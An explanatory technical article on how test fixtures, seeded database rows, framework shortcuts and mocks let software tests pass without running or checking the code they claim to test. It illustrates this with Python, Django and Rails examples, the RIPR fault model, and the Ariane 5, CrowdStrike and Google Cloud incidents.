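# Test fixtures and mocks that let tests pass without running the code they claim to check

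## What test fixtures are and how a passing test can miss the code

An automated software test is a short program that runs part of a larger program and checks the result. Developers collect tests in a suite, run the suite after every change, and take a run without failures (a "green" run) as a sign that the software still works. A test may pass because the code is right, but it may also pass because the code never ran, because it ran on data that could not expose a mistake, or because nothing compared the result with the right answer. Which of these happened often depends on what the programmer set up before the test ran.

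### The parts of a test

*Fixtures*, a chapter in the manual for the PHP testing framework PHPUnit, gives the usual structure of a test as "Arrange, Act, Assert". The test sets up what it needs, runs the code, and then checks that the expected result occurred. Many tests also clean up at the end. An assertion makes the test fail when a condition is false, for example when a sum that should be 4 comes out as 5. Assertions are the most common kind of oracle, which is any means of determining whether a result is right.

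The arranging step produces the fixture. Meszaros (2004), in *A Pattern Language for Setting Up XUnit Test Fixtures*, defined it as "everything you need to have in place to run the test", including objects in memory or on disk, database records, and the state of any other component the code depends on. Real Python's glossary entry *test fixture* adds files at known paths and, for embedded systems, the state of a device. In NUnit, a testing framework for Microsoft's .NET, programmers also label a whole class of tests "TestFixture", although Los Techies' *Disambiguating a test fixture* (2009) points out that the fixture proper is the set of preconditions, not the class.

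A test can set up a system's starting state in two ways. If it needs a registered customer, for example, it can call the registration code or write a finished customer record straight into the database. Meszaros calls the first front-door setup and the second back-door setup. Records or settings created through back-door setup are seeded state. Seeding is quick, but it skips part of the production path, the sequence of real code that runs when a user or another system triggers the behaviour.

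### Stand-ins for real components

A fixture can also replace a real component with a test double. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, took the name from film stunt doubles, who need to resemble the actor only as closely as the scene requires. A test double likewise accepts the same calls as the real component but implements only the behaviour the test needs. There are five kinds, illustrated below with a website that stores a new user's e-mail address in a database and then sends a welcome message.

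| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fills a place that the code never uses | An empty object instead of the mail client, in a test where registration fails before any mail goes out |
| Stub | Returns answers that the programmer fixed in advance | A mail client that always reports a timeout |
| Spy | Records the calls it receives, so that the test can check them afterwards | A mail client that keeps a list of the addresses it received |
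| Mock | Checks the calls it receives against expectations that the programmer set beforehand | A mail client that fails the test unless it receives exactly one call, with the right address |
| Fake | Does the real job in a simplified way | A database that keeps its rows in memory |

Many programmers call all five kinds "mocks", because mocking frameworks produce stubs as easily as mocks in the narrow sense. These frameworks are libraries, such as Mockito for Java, that create a double in a line or two. Trenk and Bly avoid the term "mocking" in *Test Doubles*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, because of this ambiguity.

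Speed is a common reason for using test doubles. Meszaros and his colleagues replaced an entire database with tables in memory, and their tests ran 50 times faster on average. The gain was so large because a test with a real database writes records during setup, reads or changes them during the action, and deletes them during cleanup. Trenk and Bly add that a suite with thousands of tests against real servers and databases would probably take hours to run.

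Doubles also make tests repeatable. One of Meszaros's examples is a component that displays the time and should show "Midnight" at twelve. A test that reads the real clock would pass only at midnight, but replacing the clock with a stub lets it pass at any hour. Stubs can also produce errors that are hard to provoke on purpose, such as a mail server that stops responding halfway through. Some real components cost too much to call in tests. Trenk and Bly's example is a credit card service, where every test run would incur transaction fees.

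These are good reasons to use doubles, and few large suites could do without them. Still, a test with a double runs the system in a configuration that no user will encounter, so Meszaros recommends at least one test that runs without it. He also says that programmers new to stubs often make the mistake of replacing part of the code they are trying to test. Programmers have long disagreed about how far to go with doubles.

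### A login test that never runs the registration code

The following Python code is a simplified version of the website's code for user accounts, without passwords. The function `db.find` returns the row whose address matches exactly, or `None` if none does.

```python
class User:
    def __init__(self, email):
        self.email = email
    def save(self):
        email = self.email.lower()
        if db.find(email):
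            raise DuplicateEmail(email)
        db.insert(email)

def register(form, mailer):
    User(form["email"]).save()
    mailer.send_welcome(form["email"])

def login(email):
    return db.find(email.lower())

def test_registered_user_can_log_in():
    db.insert("ada@example.com")      # fixture: a seeded row
    assert login("Ada@Example.com") is not None
```

When someone registers, `save()` converts the address to lower case, rejects it if already in the database, and otherwise stores it. Then `register()` uses the mail client to send a welcome message. `login()` also converts the address to lower case before searching, so Ada can type hers with or without capitals.

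The test at the bottom passes. If a programmer deletes the body of `save()`, new users still get welcome messages, but their registrations aren't saved and they can't log in. The test still passes, because the fixture inserts the row that `save()` should have produced.

The test would fail if a programmer removed the conversion to lower case from `login()`, but its name suggests that it checks whether a registered user can log in. That also depends on `register()` and `save()`, so they belong to the code under test, meaning the production code that the test is supposed to check, but the test calls neither. Whoever wrote the fixture knew that `save()` stores addresses in lower case and typed the row to match. The row therefore reflects an assumption about `save()` and stays the same even if the method changes.

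### Four conditions for exposing a fault

"Bug" is too vague a word for explaining how such a test goes wrong. Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of course slides based on Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt's textbook *Introduction to Software Testing*, separates three things. A fault is a defect in the source code. An error is an incorrect internal state that arises when the defective code runs. A failure is incorrect behaviour that is visible from outside. A test exposes a fault only if it meets four conditions:

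1. **Reachability:** the test runs the faulty code.
2. **Infection:** the fault makes the program's state incorrect, for example the value of a variable.
3. **Propagation:** the incorrect state spreads to an output or to the program's final state.
4. **Revealability:** an assertion checks the part of the output or final state that is wrong.

*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) traces the first three conditions to early work by Morell, Offutt and others, and credits Li and Offutt with the fourth. The conditions' initials give the RIPR model its name. All four are necessary for a test to detect a fault, so a test that misses any one of them passes despite the fault.

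A smaller fault than an empty method shows how a fixture can block each condition. Suppose a programmer removes `.lower()` from `save()`. When a user registers as `Ada@Example.com`, `save()` now stores the address with its capitals. `login()` searches for the address in lower case and finds nothing, so she can't log in.

The test in the listing doesn't meet the **reachability** condition because it uses a seeded row and never runs `save()`. Replacing `save()` with a stub would have the same effect. Programmers can look for such gaps by measuring coverage, the share of code lines or branches that the tests run.

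The same gap contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Software in its two inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement, failed while converting a number that was too large, and both units shut down. The inquiry board's report, *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), found that engineers had simulated complete flights many times before the launch with much of the real equipment in place. However, specially written software modules replaced the two inertial units in those simulations, so the faulty conversion could not run. The board accepted that simulators are sometimes unavoidable, but said they should be used only after a careful check that earlier tests had fully covered the part they replace.

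**Infection.** Suppose the programmer repairs the login test so that it calls `register()` with `ada@example.com` as the address in the form. The test now runs the faulty code in `save()`, but the fixture's address is already in lower case, so the missing conversion makes no difference and the correct row goes into the database. Praphamontripong's slides contain a similar case, a function with `x > y` where the programmer should have written `x >= y`. The inputs 5 and 3 run the faulty comparison but get the right answer, because the mistake only matters when the two numbers are equal.

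The supplier of Ariane 5's inertial unit had tested the real unit rigorously on its own, but never with the trajectory of an Ariane 5 flight. Lions and the board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the failure. Their second recommendation, printed in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, calls for tests with realistic input data and as much real equipment as is technically feasible.

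In a more recent case, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers on 19 July 2024. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of a new type of detection rule listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases with hand-picked data, in which the 21st field always held a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything. The program therefore didn't need to inspect a 21st value and never tried to read the missing one. The July update contained the first rule with a specific pattern in that field, which made the program read past the end of its data and crash. One could also call this a reachability problem, because the tests ran the matching code but their data never triggered the invalid read. CrowdStrike has since added automated tests that put a specific pattern in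 every field.

**Propagation.** Suppose the test registers `Ada@Example.com`, capitals included, but uses a fake in-memory database that was written, for convenience, to convert every address to lower case. The state inside `save()` is wrong because `email` still contains capitals. But the fake converts the address when storing it, so `login()` finds the row and the test passes. The same code locks Ada out in production, where the database compares addresses exactly.

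The input data alone can also keep an error from reaching the result. Praphamontripong gives the example of a function that should count the zeros in a list but starts at the second element. Given the list 4, 6, 0, it skips the 4 and still returns the correct count of 1. Given 0, 4, 6, it skips the only zero and returns 0, so a test that expects 1 fails.

**Revealability.** In the last variant, the test uses an address with capitals and a database that compares addresses exactly, so the wrong row is visible. The fixture also supplies a mock mail client, and the test checks only that the mock received one request for a welcome message. The test passes because the mock received that request and no assertion checks the row.

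Du and colleagues illustrate the same omission with a subscription account that holds 10 units of money. A monthly charge of 10 should leave the balance at 0 and the membership active. They alter one comparison so that a balance of 0 cancels the membership. The test still passes because it checks only that the charge succeeded and that the balance is 0. An assertion that the membership is still active would have exposed the fault.

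Du and colleagues measured how often faults get through each stage by running the tests of ten open-source Java projects against 43,577 mutants, which are copies of the code with one small deliberate fault each. In more than 1.1 million test runs, they compared the mutant's state with the original program's, first when the altered method ended and again when the test ended. They also ran the original program ten times to exclude values that vary by chance.

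In runs that reached the altered code, the state became incorrect in 64.3% to 94.1% of cases, depending on the project. The incorrect state lasted to the end of the test in 84.9% to 92.6% of those cases. Where a difference was present at the end, the test failed in 60.3% to 95.2% of runs in nine of the projects, but in only about 29% in the tenth, jline-reader, as calculated from the published shares. Some tests failed because of a crash rather than an assertion. In the commons-cli project, the altered method ended abnormally, for instance with an exception, in about 30% of the failing runs that the researchers examined for this.

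In these projects, an incorrect state usually lasted long enough for an assertion to catch it, but that assertion was often missing. The result may not carry over to suites that rely heavily on test doubles. Du and colleagues deliberately chose projects that make little use of mocking libraries, and they excluded every run that did not reach the fault. The login test with its seeded row also does not reach the fault.

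## Checking what seeded data and test-only shortcuts skip

Seeding a row, as the login test does, isn't a mistake in itself. Fifty tests that need a registered user don't all have to go through the registration form, as long as one other test runs the registration code and checks what it stored. A reviewer can look for that other test in four steps:

1. List everything the test prepares before it acts: rows, files, settings, a logged-in user, replaced components.
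2. For each item, name the production code that would normally create it.
3. Look for a test that runs this code and has an assertion about what the code produced.
4. If there is one, compare the fixture with what the code produces today.

In the login test, the list has one item, the row for `ada@example.com`. Normally, `register()` creates this row by calling `save()`. The test with the mock mail client runs this code but has no assertion about the row, so it doesn't count as a check. The gap remains until a test registers `Ada@Example.com` and checks that the database holds the address in lower case.

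The fourth step matters when the code changes after someone writes the fixture. Suppose the website starts marking new accounts as unconfirmed until the user clicks a link in the welcome message. If the old fixture rows count as confirmed, the tests log in with new accounts that are already confirmed, which registration no longer creates.

Identifying which code was skipped is often the hardest part, because the test doesn't show it. The framework that loads the data or simulates the login may skip production code by design, and a reviewer has to know where it does so.

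### Fixture files in Django and Rails

In the web frameworks Django (for Python) and Ruby on Rails (for Ruby), "fixture" has a narrower meaning, a file of database records that the framework loads for tests. Both frameworks write these records to the database without running much of the application's own code.

A Django model is a class that describes a database table, and programmers often put rules for new records in its `save()` method. The user accounts from the earlier example could look like this:

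```python
class User(models.Model):
    email = models.EmailField(unique=True)

    def save(self, *args, **kwargs):
        self.email = self.email.lower()
        super().save(*args, **kwargs)
```

A matching fixture file would contain this record:

```json
[{"model": "accounts.user", "pk": 1,
  "fields": {"email": "ada@example.com"}}]
```

According to Django's manual page *Fixtures*, the framework writes fixture data to the database unchanged, without calling the model's `save()`. A programmer could therefore delete the `lower()` line from `save()`, and every test that gets its users from the file would still pass. `unique=True` is safer because the database enforces it, rejecting a second row with the same address however the row was added. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on rules that exist only in the application's code.

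Django's developers explain the design in a source code comment, saying that the loaded data should be exactly what the file contains. That makes sense for someone who is restoring saved records and doesn't want `save()` to alter them. It also means that fixture files exported from an existing database preserve the output of whatever version of `save()` was in use at the time.

Django also sends signals, which are notifications that other parts of the program can react to. It sends `pre_save` before it stores a record, `post_save` afterwards, and `m2m_changed` when many-to-many links between records change. While loading a fixture, Django still sends these signals but adds the value `raw=True`. The functions that receive them, called handlers, can check this value and stop early:

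```python
def create_profile(instance, **kwargs):
    if kwargs["raw"]:
        return
    Profile.objects.create(user=instance)
```

In this example, the handler creates a profile for every new user except those loaded from a fixture file, which has to supply a finished profile itself. If the last line breaks, people who register get no profile, but users loaded from the file in tests still have one.

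The 2008 request *loaddata management command should provide option to disable signals*, by chrisdpratt, shows why a handler may need to stop early. It described a handler that sent a welcome e-mail to each new user. Loading test data with Django's `loaddata` command triggered the handler, which sent unwanted messages or made the loading fail. chrisdpratt proposed an option to switch off all signals. Malcolm Tredinnick objected that some handlers, such as one that creates a user profile, must run wherever the data comes from. Another developer later pointed out that each handler could already check `raw` to determine whether to do its work, and Django's developers closed the request without adding the option. Searching a Django project for `raw` is a quick way to find handlers that don't do their normal work when fixtures load. Handlers in third-party packages need the same search, and one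 participant in the discussion had run into trouble with such a package.

Rails loads fixtures from text files, normally one per model, and inserts the records straight into the tables. BigBinary's *Tricks and Tips for using Fixtures effectively in Rails* (2014) explains that the records therefore skip validations and callbacks. Validations are rules a model checks before saving a record, for example that an address isn't empty. Callbacks are functions that run before or after saving, for example to convert the address to lower case.

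BigBinary even uses the gap to set the time of a user's last activity. The fixture gives the time as the text `now`, Rails passes the text on unchanged, and PostgreSQL replaces it with the current time.

Skipping validations can hide faults in two ways. If someone deletes the rule against empty addresses, tests that use fixture users still pass. A fixture can also contain a user without an address, in which case tests check how the program treats a user the real application would have rejected. The Ruby on Rails manual page *ActiveRecord::FixtureSet* describes the purpose of fixtures as providing stable, predictable sample data, and direct insertion does this well. The page introduces fixtures with a file of two websites and a test that checks whether `WebSite.count` is 2. This test clearly shows that loading works, but in a real suite it would check little beyond the fixture file.

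### Shortcuts around logins, security checks and commits

Test tools also skip code when a test performs an action. Django's test client is a simulated browser that passes requests directly to the framework, without a web server. Django's *Testing tools* describes two ways to log a user in with it. `login()` takes a user name and password and runs the site's normal authentication code. `force_login()` takes only the user record and skips authentication, so it works even for a deactivated account.

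Suppose a company deactivates the accounts of people who leave, and a programmer accidentally removes the check that stops them from logging in. Tests that use `force_login()` can't fail because of this mistake. Catching it requires a test that calls `login()` for a deactivated account and expects a refusal. There is another gap on sites with several authentication methods, because `force_login()` assigns the first one in the settings unless the test names another.

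Tests use the shortcut for speed. Password hashing, the conversion that protects stored passwords, is slow on purpose, and a test of the invoice page doesn't depend on how the user logged in. As a compromise, Django's developers also suggest keeping `login()` but configuring a weaker, faster hashing method for tests.

Sometimes a test fails because its fixture skipped necessary code. For example, `login()` rejects the user if the fixture stores a plain password where the hash should be. Skipping code is dangerous when the fixture already contains a correct result, such as a valid hash, because the test can then pass even if the skipped code is broken.

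The test client also switches off protection against cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request, such as an order to transfer money, to another site where the visitor is logged in. Django defends against this by requiring each form to include a secret token that the attacker's page can't read. If a programmer leaves the token out of the registration form, Django rejects every real registration, but the test client still submits the data successfully. If a programmer exempts the money-transfer page from the check, tests using the ordinary client won't reveal that the page is open to attack.

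This default is probably for convenience, since it lets a test send form data without first fetching the page that contains the token. Creating the client with `enforce_csrf_checks=True` turns the protection back on. A reviewer should look for at least one test that sends a request without a token and checks that it is rejected, and one that submits the real form with its token.

A smaller difference is that the test client doesn't follow the expiry rules of cookies, the pieces of data that a site stores in the browser. If an online shop gives its shopping-basket cookie a lifetime of one second instead of one month, customers lose their baskets almost at once. But the test client keeps sending the cookie, so the test still finds the basket.

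Running tests inside database transactions hides a different kind of fault. A transaction groups changes that the program then either commits, making them permanent, or rolls back, undoing them all. Django's usual test class, `TestCase`, runs each test inside a transaction and rolls it back at the end. This restores the database faster than emptying all its tables, but the test's changes are never committed.

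`select_for_update()` locks database rows so that two requests can't change them at the same time, and Django requires it to run inside a transaction. If the programmer forgot to open one, the code fails in production but works in the test, because `TestCase` has already opened a transaction.

Tests can also skip work that should wait for a commit. A website may use `transaction.on_commit()` to send a welcome message only after the database has permanently stored the new account. Django's `TestCase` doesn't commit the test's transaction, so the function that sends the message doesn't run. An assertion about the new row passes even if that function would crash. `captureOnCommitCallbacks(execute=True)` runs such functions during a test. By default, `execute` is false and Django only collects the functions, so a test that counts them may still not run any.

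Rails tests can also run inside an outer transaction, and the application's own transactions then can't commit until the outer one does. The Rails developers therefore advise against using this setup to test whether a transaction works. Django's slower `TransactionTestCase` allows real commits and empties the tables afterwards. Most tests don't need it, but tests of code that locks rows or waits for commits do.

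### Replaced settings, components and databases

Many suites replace parts of the application with simpler ones, either in the test itself or in a settings file that applies to all tests. For example, a Django test can use `RequestFactory` to build a request and pass it directly to the view, the function that answers it. This skips middleware, which handles tasks common to many pages, such as identifying the logged-in user, and routing, which chooses the view for an address.

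`RequestFactory` makes it easy to test a view on its own, but the test gives the same result even if the routing sends `/invoices/` to the wrong view or a middleware change lets unauthorised users in. In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, Leith (2026) found this kind of bypass outside web frameworks too. Leith undid past code changes in three Python projects and reran the tests that had been added with them. Some tests still passed because they took a route through the program that the change didn't affect. More often, the test ran the old code, but its assertion held for both the old behaviour and the new.

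Programmers can also change settings for a single test. Django's example of a page-caching test removes the middleware for sessions, authentication and messages, which gives the test a simple page to cache. But without logged-in users, the test can't check whether the cache shows one user's private page to another.

An override may also fail to take effect. Django reads some settings only when it starts, so a later change appears in the settings object while the framework keeps using the old value. A misspelled name in a request to remove a middleware component leaves the component in place, because removing a name that isn't in the list has no effect. A reviewer who relies on a test that uses an override should confirm that the override changes some visible behaviour.

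Django's test runner automatically stores outgoing e-mail in a list in memory instead of sending it. Tests can check the number of messages, the recipients and the text, but they skip delivery. A wrong password for the mail server would therefore stop all welcome messages in production without failing a test. A check of the deployed system has to cover delivery.

The database itself may also be a substitute. Teams often run tests on SQLite, a small database that can keep all its data in memory, while production uses PostgreSQL or MySQL. The tests run faster and need no database server, but they skip the production database's own rules. For instance, SQLite ignores the maximum length declared for a text column, whereas PostgreSQL rejects a value that is too long. If a registration form accepts names of 200 characters but the column allows only 100, a 200-character name is saved in the tests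 but causes an error in production.

MySQL's older storage engine, MyISAM, doesn't support transactions or check references between tables. It loads a fixture with an order for a customer who doesn't exist without an error, but a database that checks these references would reject it.

A lighter database can also reduce the number of tests that run. Django lets programmers mark a test to run only on databases with a certain feature, such as transactions. On a database without that feature, the runner skips the test and reports the reason, but the suite still passes. The skipped tests cover features where the lighter database differs from the production one. Before accepting a passing run on a substitute database, a reviewer should read the list of skipped tests and find out whether the team also runs the suite on the production database.

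### Data that cannot tell right from wrong

A test can avoid all these shortcuts and still miss a fault because of the values in its fixture. In the RIPR model, such a test meets the reachability condition but fails at infection or propagation. To find such values, a reviewer can imagine a likely mistake in the code and work out what the faulty version would return for the test's input. If it would return the same result as the correct version, the test can't detect that mistake.

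Leith documents a clear case in Extractor, a program that an AI model wrote to analyse compiled Apple software. Its function `resolve_image` looks up a compiled file, called an image, and returns the file's address in memory. It tries three rules in order. Rule 1 looks for an image whose full path matches the query exactly. Rule 2 recognises the main file of a software framework. Rule 3 accepts any image whose path contains the query, provided there is only one. The following simplified version leaves out rule 2:

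```python
def resolve_image(cache, query):
    if query in cache:                              # rule 1
        return cache[query]
    matches = [p for p in cache if query in p]      # rule 3
    if len(matches) == 1:
        return cache[matches[0]]
    return None

def test_exact_path_wins():
    path = "/usr/lib/libz.dylib"
    cache = {path: 4096}
    assert resolve_image(cache, path) == 4096
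```

According to its description, the original test checked that an exact match takes priority even when a shorter name would also match. But its cache held only one image, and the test searched for that image by its full path. Every string contains itself, so rule 3 finds the same image as rule 1 and returns the same address. Leith confirmed the problem by disabling rule 1 and rerunning the original test, which still passed.

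The remedy was a second image whose path contains the first path as a part. In the simplified version, `/backup/usr/lib/libz.dylib` would do:

| Images in the cache | Result with rule 1 | Result without rule 1 |
|---|---|---|
| `/usr/lib/libz.dylib` only | 4096 | 4096, because rule 3 finds one match |
| Both images | 4096 | `None`, because rule 3 finds two matches |

The assertion didn't have to change because its expected value was right. But with one image in the cache, the faulty function produced that value too.

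Tests whose fixtures contain a single record often miss faults in how code selects records, because the first, last, newest and only record are all the same. Suppose a shop's page should list the logged-in customer's orders, but the programmer forgets to filter by customer. The page looks correct when the database has only one customer. Adding a second customer with their own order exposes the fault, which in production would show customers each other's purchases.

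Another Extractor test still passed when an old rule was restored, because its fixture satisfied both that rule and its replacement. The function under test decides whether a piece of data is a group of on/off flags from a text description of its type. The AI model had replaced a broad rule with a more precise one, which requires a certain marker anywhere in the description. The fixture started with that marker, and the old rule accepted it too. With an example that the old rule accepts and the new one rejects, the test would have failed under the old rule.

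In a third case, the setup left out the only difficult situation. The code under test works out which earlier branch of a program controls a later point. A small program shows where this becomes hard:

```python
if connected:
    send(message)
else:
    store(message)
write_log()
```

The first branch controls `send()` and the second controls `store()`. The program reaches `write_log()` either way, so neither branch controls it. An analysis that chose the nearest branch above would be right about `send()` and `store()` but wrong about `write_log()`. The test in Extractor built two branches but never joined them again, so it had no equivalent of `write_log()`, and no assertion could have caught this error.

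Such setups seem uncommon, at least in well-maintained projects. The AI agents that graded tests for Leith found moderate or serious setup problems in 3 of 298 tests from Extractor, 3 of 342 from Django and 5 of 344 from the data-analysis library pandas. They probably missed some, since a faulty fixture can look reasonable.

### Two outages that earlier checks could not predict

The wildcard in CrowdStrike's test data had the same effect as the single image in the cache. It matched anything, so the program never had to read the 21st value, which was missing. CrowdStrike's stress test had the same weakness as the 12 automated tests, because it used a rule that matched every possible value. The first rules CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard in the 21st field. The new type of rule had been part of the product since February 2024, and those early rules worked without trouble, but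 their success was no evidence about the 21st field because none of them used it.

CrowdStrike's validation program did check the rule that caused the crash before release. It compared the rule with the definition of its rule type, on the assumption that the software on customers' computers would supply a value for every field listed there. The row in the login test relied on a similar assumption about production code. Running the new rule in the real software would have shown that some of those values were not supplied.

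CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the affected product's Windows installations were online again on 29 July, ten days after the faulty update. The company now compares the number of listed fields with the number of supplied values when it builds the software. It also tests every new rule, rather than only the first of each type, and releases rules in stages.

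At Google Cloud, the faulty code didn't run before the outage. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google's incident report as reprinted by its customer Ventrata, describes a fault in Service Control, the system that checks whether requests to Google's services are authorised and within their usage limits. On 29 May 2025, Google added a check to this system and released it region by region, which should reveal problems while they affect only a few users. But the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and none of the regions had one during the release.

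On 12 June, someone added such a policy with unintended blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing value, and Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40, although one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The whole incident lasted from 10:51 a.m. to 6:18 p.m. Pacific time, according to Google's report, as cited in CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*.

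The report doesn't describe the automated tests for the new check, so the incident is evidence about the release procedure, not about a test suite. The procedure didn't include a policy that would trigger the new code, let alone one with blank fields. A complete policy would have triggered the new code but might not have made it crash.

Google's own explanation focuses more on a missing feature flag, a switch that lets a company turn on new code for a few projects at a time. According to Ventrata's copy of the report, a flag would have let Google catch the problem in its staging environment, where it tries out changes before customers use them. That is certain only if staging had received a policy with blank fields. Even without such a policy in staging, a flag would have limited the crash to the projects where the new check was active.

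## Checking what mocks and other stand-ins hide

A fixture file supplies the results of code that should have run before the test, while a test double replaces code that should run during it. With a double, the test can't show what the replaced code would have computed, stored or rejected. Doubles are easy to find, though, because the line that creates one usually names the component it replaces.

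The examples below use Python's standard library for test doubles, which calls them all mocks. According to its manual page, *unittest.mock*, a `Mock` object creates each method when code first accesses it and records every call. By default, the method accepts any arguments and returns another mock. The `patch` function replaces a real function or class with a mock during a test and restores the original afterwards.

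### Replacing the code under test

The simplest mistake is to replace the very code that the test should check:

```python
def test_register_saves_user():
    with patch.object(User, "save") as save:
        register({"email": "Ada@Example.com"}, Mock())
    save.assert_called_once()
```

The test runs the real `register()` but not the real `save()`. A programmer could delete the body of `save()` and the test would still pass, because it checks only that `register()` calls a method of that name. Patching `save()` would be harmless in a test of the welcome message, as long as another test ran the real `save()`.

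The patched name, `save`, also appears in the test's name, which suggests that the test replaces the method it is meant to check. To confirm this, a reviewer can make `save()` raise an exception in its first line and rerun the test. If the test still passes, it never ran the method.

A patch in the wrong place causes a less obvious problem. Imagine a version of the website in which the file `accounts.py` imports a function with `from mail import send_welcome`. The file then has its own reference to the function, and a patch of `mail.send_welcome` doesn't affect it:

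```python
def test_duplicate_gets_no_welcome():
    db.insert("ada@example.com")
    with patch("mail.send_welcome") as send:
        with pytest.raises(DuplicateEmail):
            accounts.register({"email": "ada@example.com"})
    send.assert_not_called()
```

If `register()` wrongly sends a message before it checks for duplicates, the real function sends it. The assertion still passes because it checks a mock that no code calls. A reviewer who finds `assert_not_called()` should look for a second test in which the same patch does record a call.

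### Returning the expected answer

In other tests, the code under test runs, but the double has already supplied the result:

```python
def test_login_finds_user():
    with patch.object(db, "find", return_value="ada@example.com"):
        assert login("Ada@Example.com") == "ada@example.com"
```

The stub returns the same value for every address, so the test passes even if a programmer removes the conversion to lower case from `login()`. Such tests are easy to recognise because the expected result is the same value the stub returns, with no calculation in between.

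Stubs are useful when the code has to process the data they return. In an example by Trenk and Bly, a stub returns a list of three transactions and the test checks that the code counts 3. The number 3 appears nowhere in the stub, so the code has to produce it.

One example of overusing stubs is a test called `creditCardIsCharged`, which stubs five functions of a payment system. The stub for `pay()` returns `false`, but the test checks only that the code called `pay()` with the right card and amount. An improved version uses a fake credit card server and checks that its most recent charge is 500 dollars. Unlike a stub, the fake has to store the payment for this check to pass.

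### Returning something the real component never returns

A stub's answer can also be wrong in a way that hides a fault. Here the programmer assumed that the mail client returns `False` when the mail server rejects a message:

```python
def welcome(email, mailer):
    if mailer.send_welcome(email):
        return "sent"
    return "try again later"

def test_rejected_message():
    mailer = Mock()
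    mailer.send_welcome.return_value = False
    assert welcome("ada@example.com", mailer) == "try again later"
```

If the real client instead returns the dictionary `{"accepted": False}`, Python treats it as true because it isn't empty. In production, `welcome()` then reports every rejected message as sent. The test can't reveal the mistake because the programmer wrote the same assumption into the function and the stub.

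Reading the test doesn't help much here, because `False` looks reasonable. A reviewer has to compare that value with the client's documentation, its type annotations or, best of all, a recorded response from the real client.

Sometimes a mock returns a value the programmer never chose. `patch` normally creates a `MagicMock`, which has default behaviour for Python's built-in operations. It has length 0 and yields no items when looped over, but it counts as true, unlike a real empty list. If a newsletter function loops over the result of a patched `db.all_users()`, the loop's body never runs, and a test that only checks for the absence of errors passes. A double with no set return value deserves a closer look wherever the code uses what it returns.

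### A mail client that changes after the test

Even a good test can lose its value when the real component changes. The website's mail client and a test for it might look like this:

```python
class Mailer:
    def send_welcome(self, address):
        ...

def test_register_sends_welcome():
    mailer = Mock()
    register({"email": "ada@example.com"}, mailer)
    mailer.send_welcome.assert_called_once_with("ada@example.com")
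```

At first, this test has little wrong with it. `register()` and `save()` both run, and the assertion fails if the code requests no message, two messages or a message to the wrong address.

Later, another programmer translates the welcome message and changes the method to `send_welcome(self, address, language)`, but forgets to update `register()`. In production, a registration now goes like this:

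1. `save()` stores the new account.
2. `register()` calls `send_welcome()` with an address but no language.
3. Python raises a `TypeError`, and the user sees an error page.
4. The user tries again, and `save()` raises `DuplicateEmail` because the account already exists.

If a function's arguments change but the code calling it doesn't, a test that replaces the function with a plain `Mock` still passes, because the mock accepts any number of arguments and the assertion still expects the old call. Python's manual describes this as a general flaw of mocking and gives it as a reason to write integration tests too, which run several real components together.

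The library can also build the double from the real class:

```python
mailer = create_autospec(Mailer, instance=True)
```

This is called autospeccing. The new double has only `Mailer`'s methods, with the same parameters. When `register()` leaves out the language, the double raises a `TypeError`, as the real client would, and the test fails. A weaker option, `Mock(spec=Mailer)`, checks only that a method exists.

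| Mistake | `Mock()` | `Mock(spec=Mailer)` | `create_autospec(Mailer, instance=True)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code calls a method that `Mailer` lacks | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The code leaves out a required argument | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The stub returns the wrong type | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The stub never raises the real client's errors | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Autospeccing compares names and parameters but not behaviour. If `send_welcome()` still took one argument but now expected a `User` object instead of an address, the double would accept the old call. Catching this mismatch requires either a test that uses the real mail client or a contract test, which runs against both the double and the real component.

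The library's developers didn't make autospeccing the default, partly because it can reject correct code. It inspects the class without creating an object, so it misses attributes set in `__init__()`. Code that reads such an attribute fails in the test although it works in production. Programmers can add the attribute to the double by hand, but its value is then another assumption to check. Autospeccing also doesn't check how code uses an attribute that the class sets to `None` by default, because the double contains an ordinary, permissive mock in its place.

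### Assertions that check nothing

A permissive mock also accepts misspelled assertions. In Python versions before 3.12, only the last of these lines was a real check:

```python
mailer.send_welcome.called_once_with("ada@example.com")
assert mailer.send_welcome.called_once_with("ada@example.com")
mailer.send_welcome.assert_called_once_with("ada@example.com")
```

The library has no assertion named `called_once_with`, so the first line creates a new method on the mock, calls it and ignores the result. The second line makes the same call and asserts that the result is true, which always holds because the result is another mock. Both lines pass even if `register()` never requests a message.

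Hrnčiar (2023), in *python-qstylizer fails to build with Python 3.12*, reported a case found while preparing packages for Fedora Linux. A test in a style-sheet library used a misspelled assertion, `called_once_with`, to check that a function had registered a new list of style rules. Older versions of Python accepted the misspelling. The test's other assertion only compared the function's result with a value that the test had given to a stub, so the test didn't check that the function registered the list. Python 3.12 rejected the misspelled line with an error and suggested the correct name.

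Python's developers have closed such gaps one at a time. Until version 3.5, a typing error in the word "assert" made a check pass silently. Since then, a mock has raised an error for unknown names that begin with `assert` or `assret`, and later releases added `asert`, `aseert` and `assrt`. mock's *Changelog*, the release history of a separately distributed copy of the library, lists two more repairs:

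- **Misspelled protection:** Programmers sometimes wrote `autospect=True` or `auto_spec=True` instead of `autospec=True`. `patch` treats unknown options as attributes for the new mock, so the test ran with an unprotected double. The library now rejects these spellings.
- **Mocks of mocks:** If a programmer used one mock as the model for another, built-in assertions on the second always passed. The library no longer allows this.

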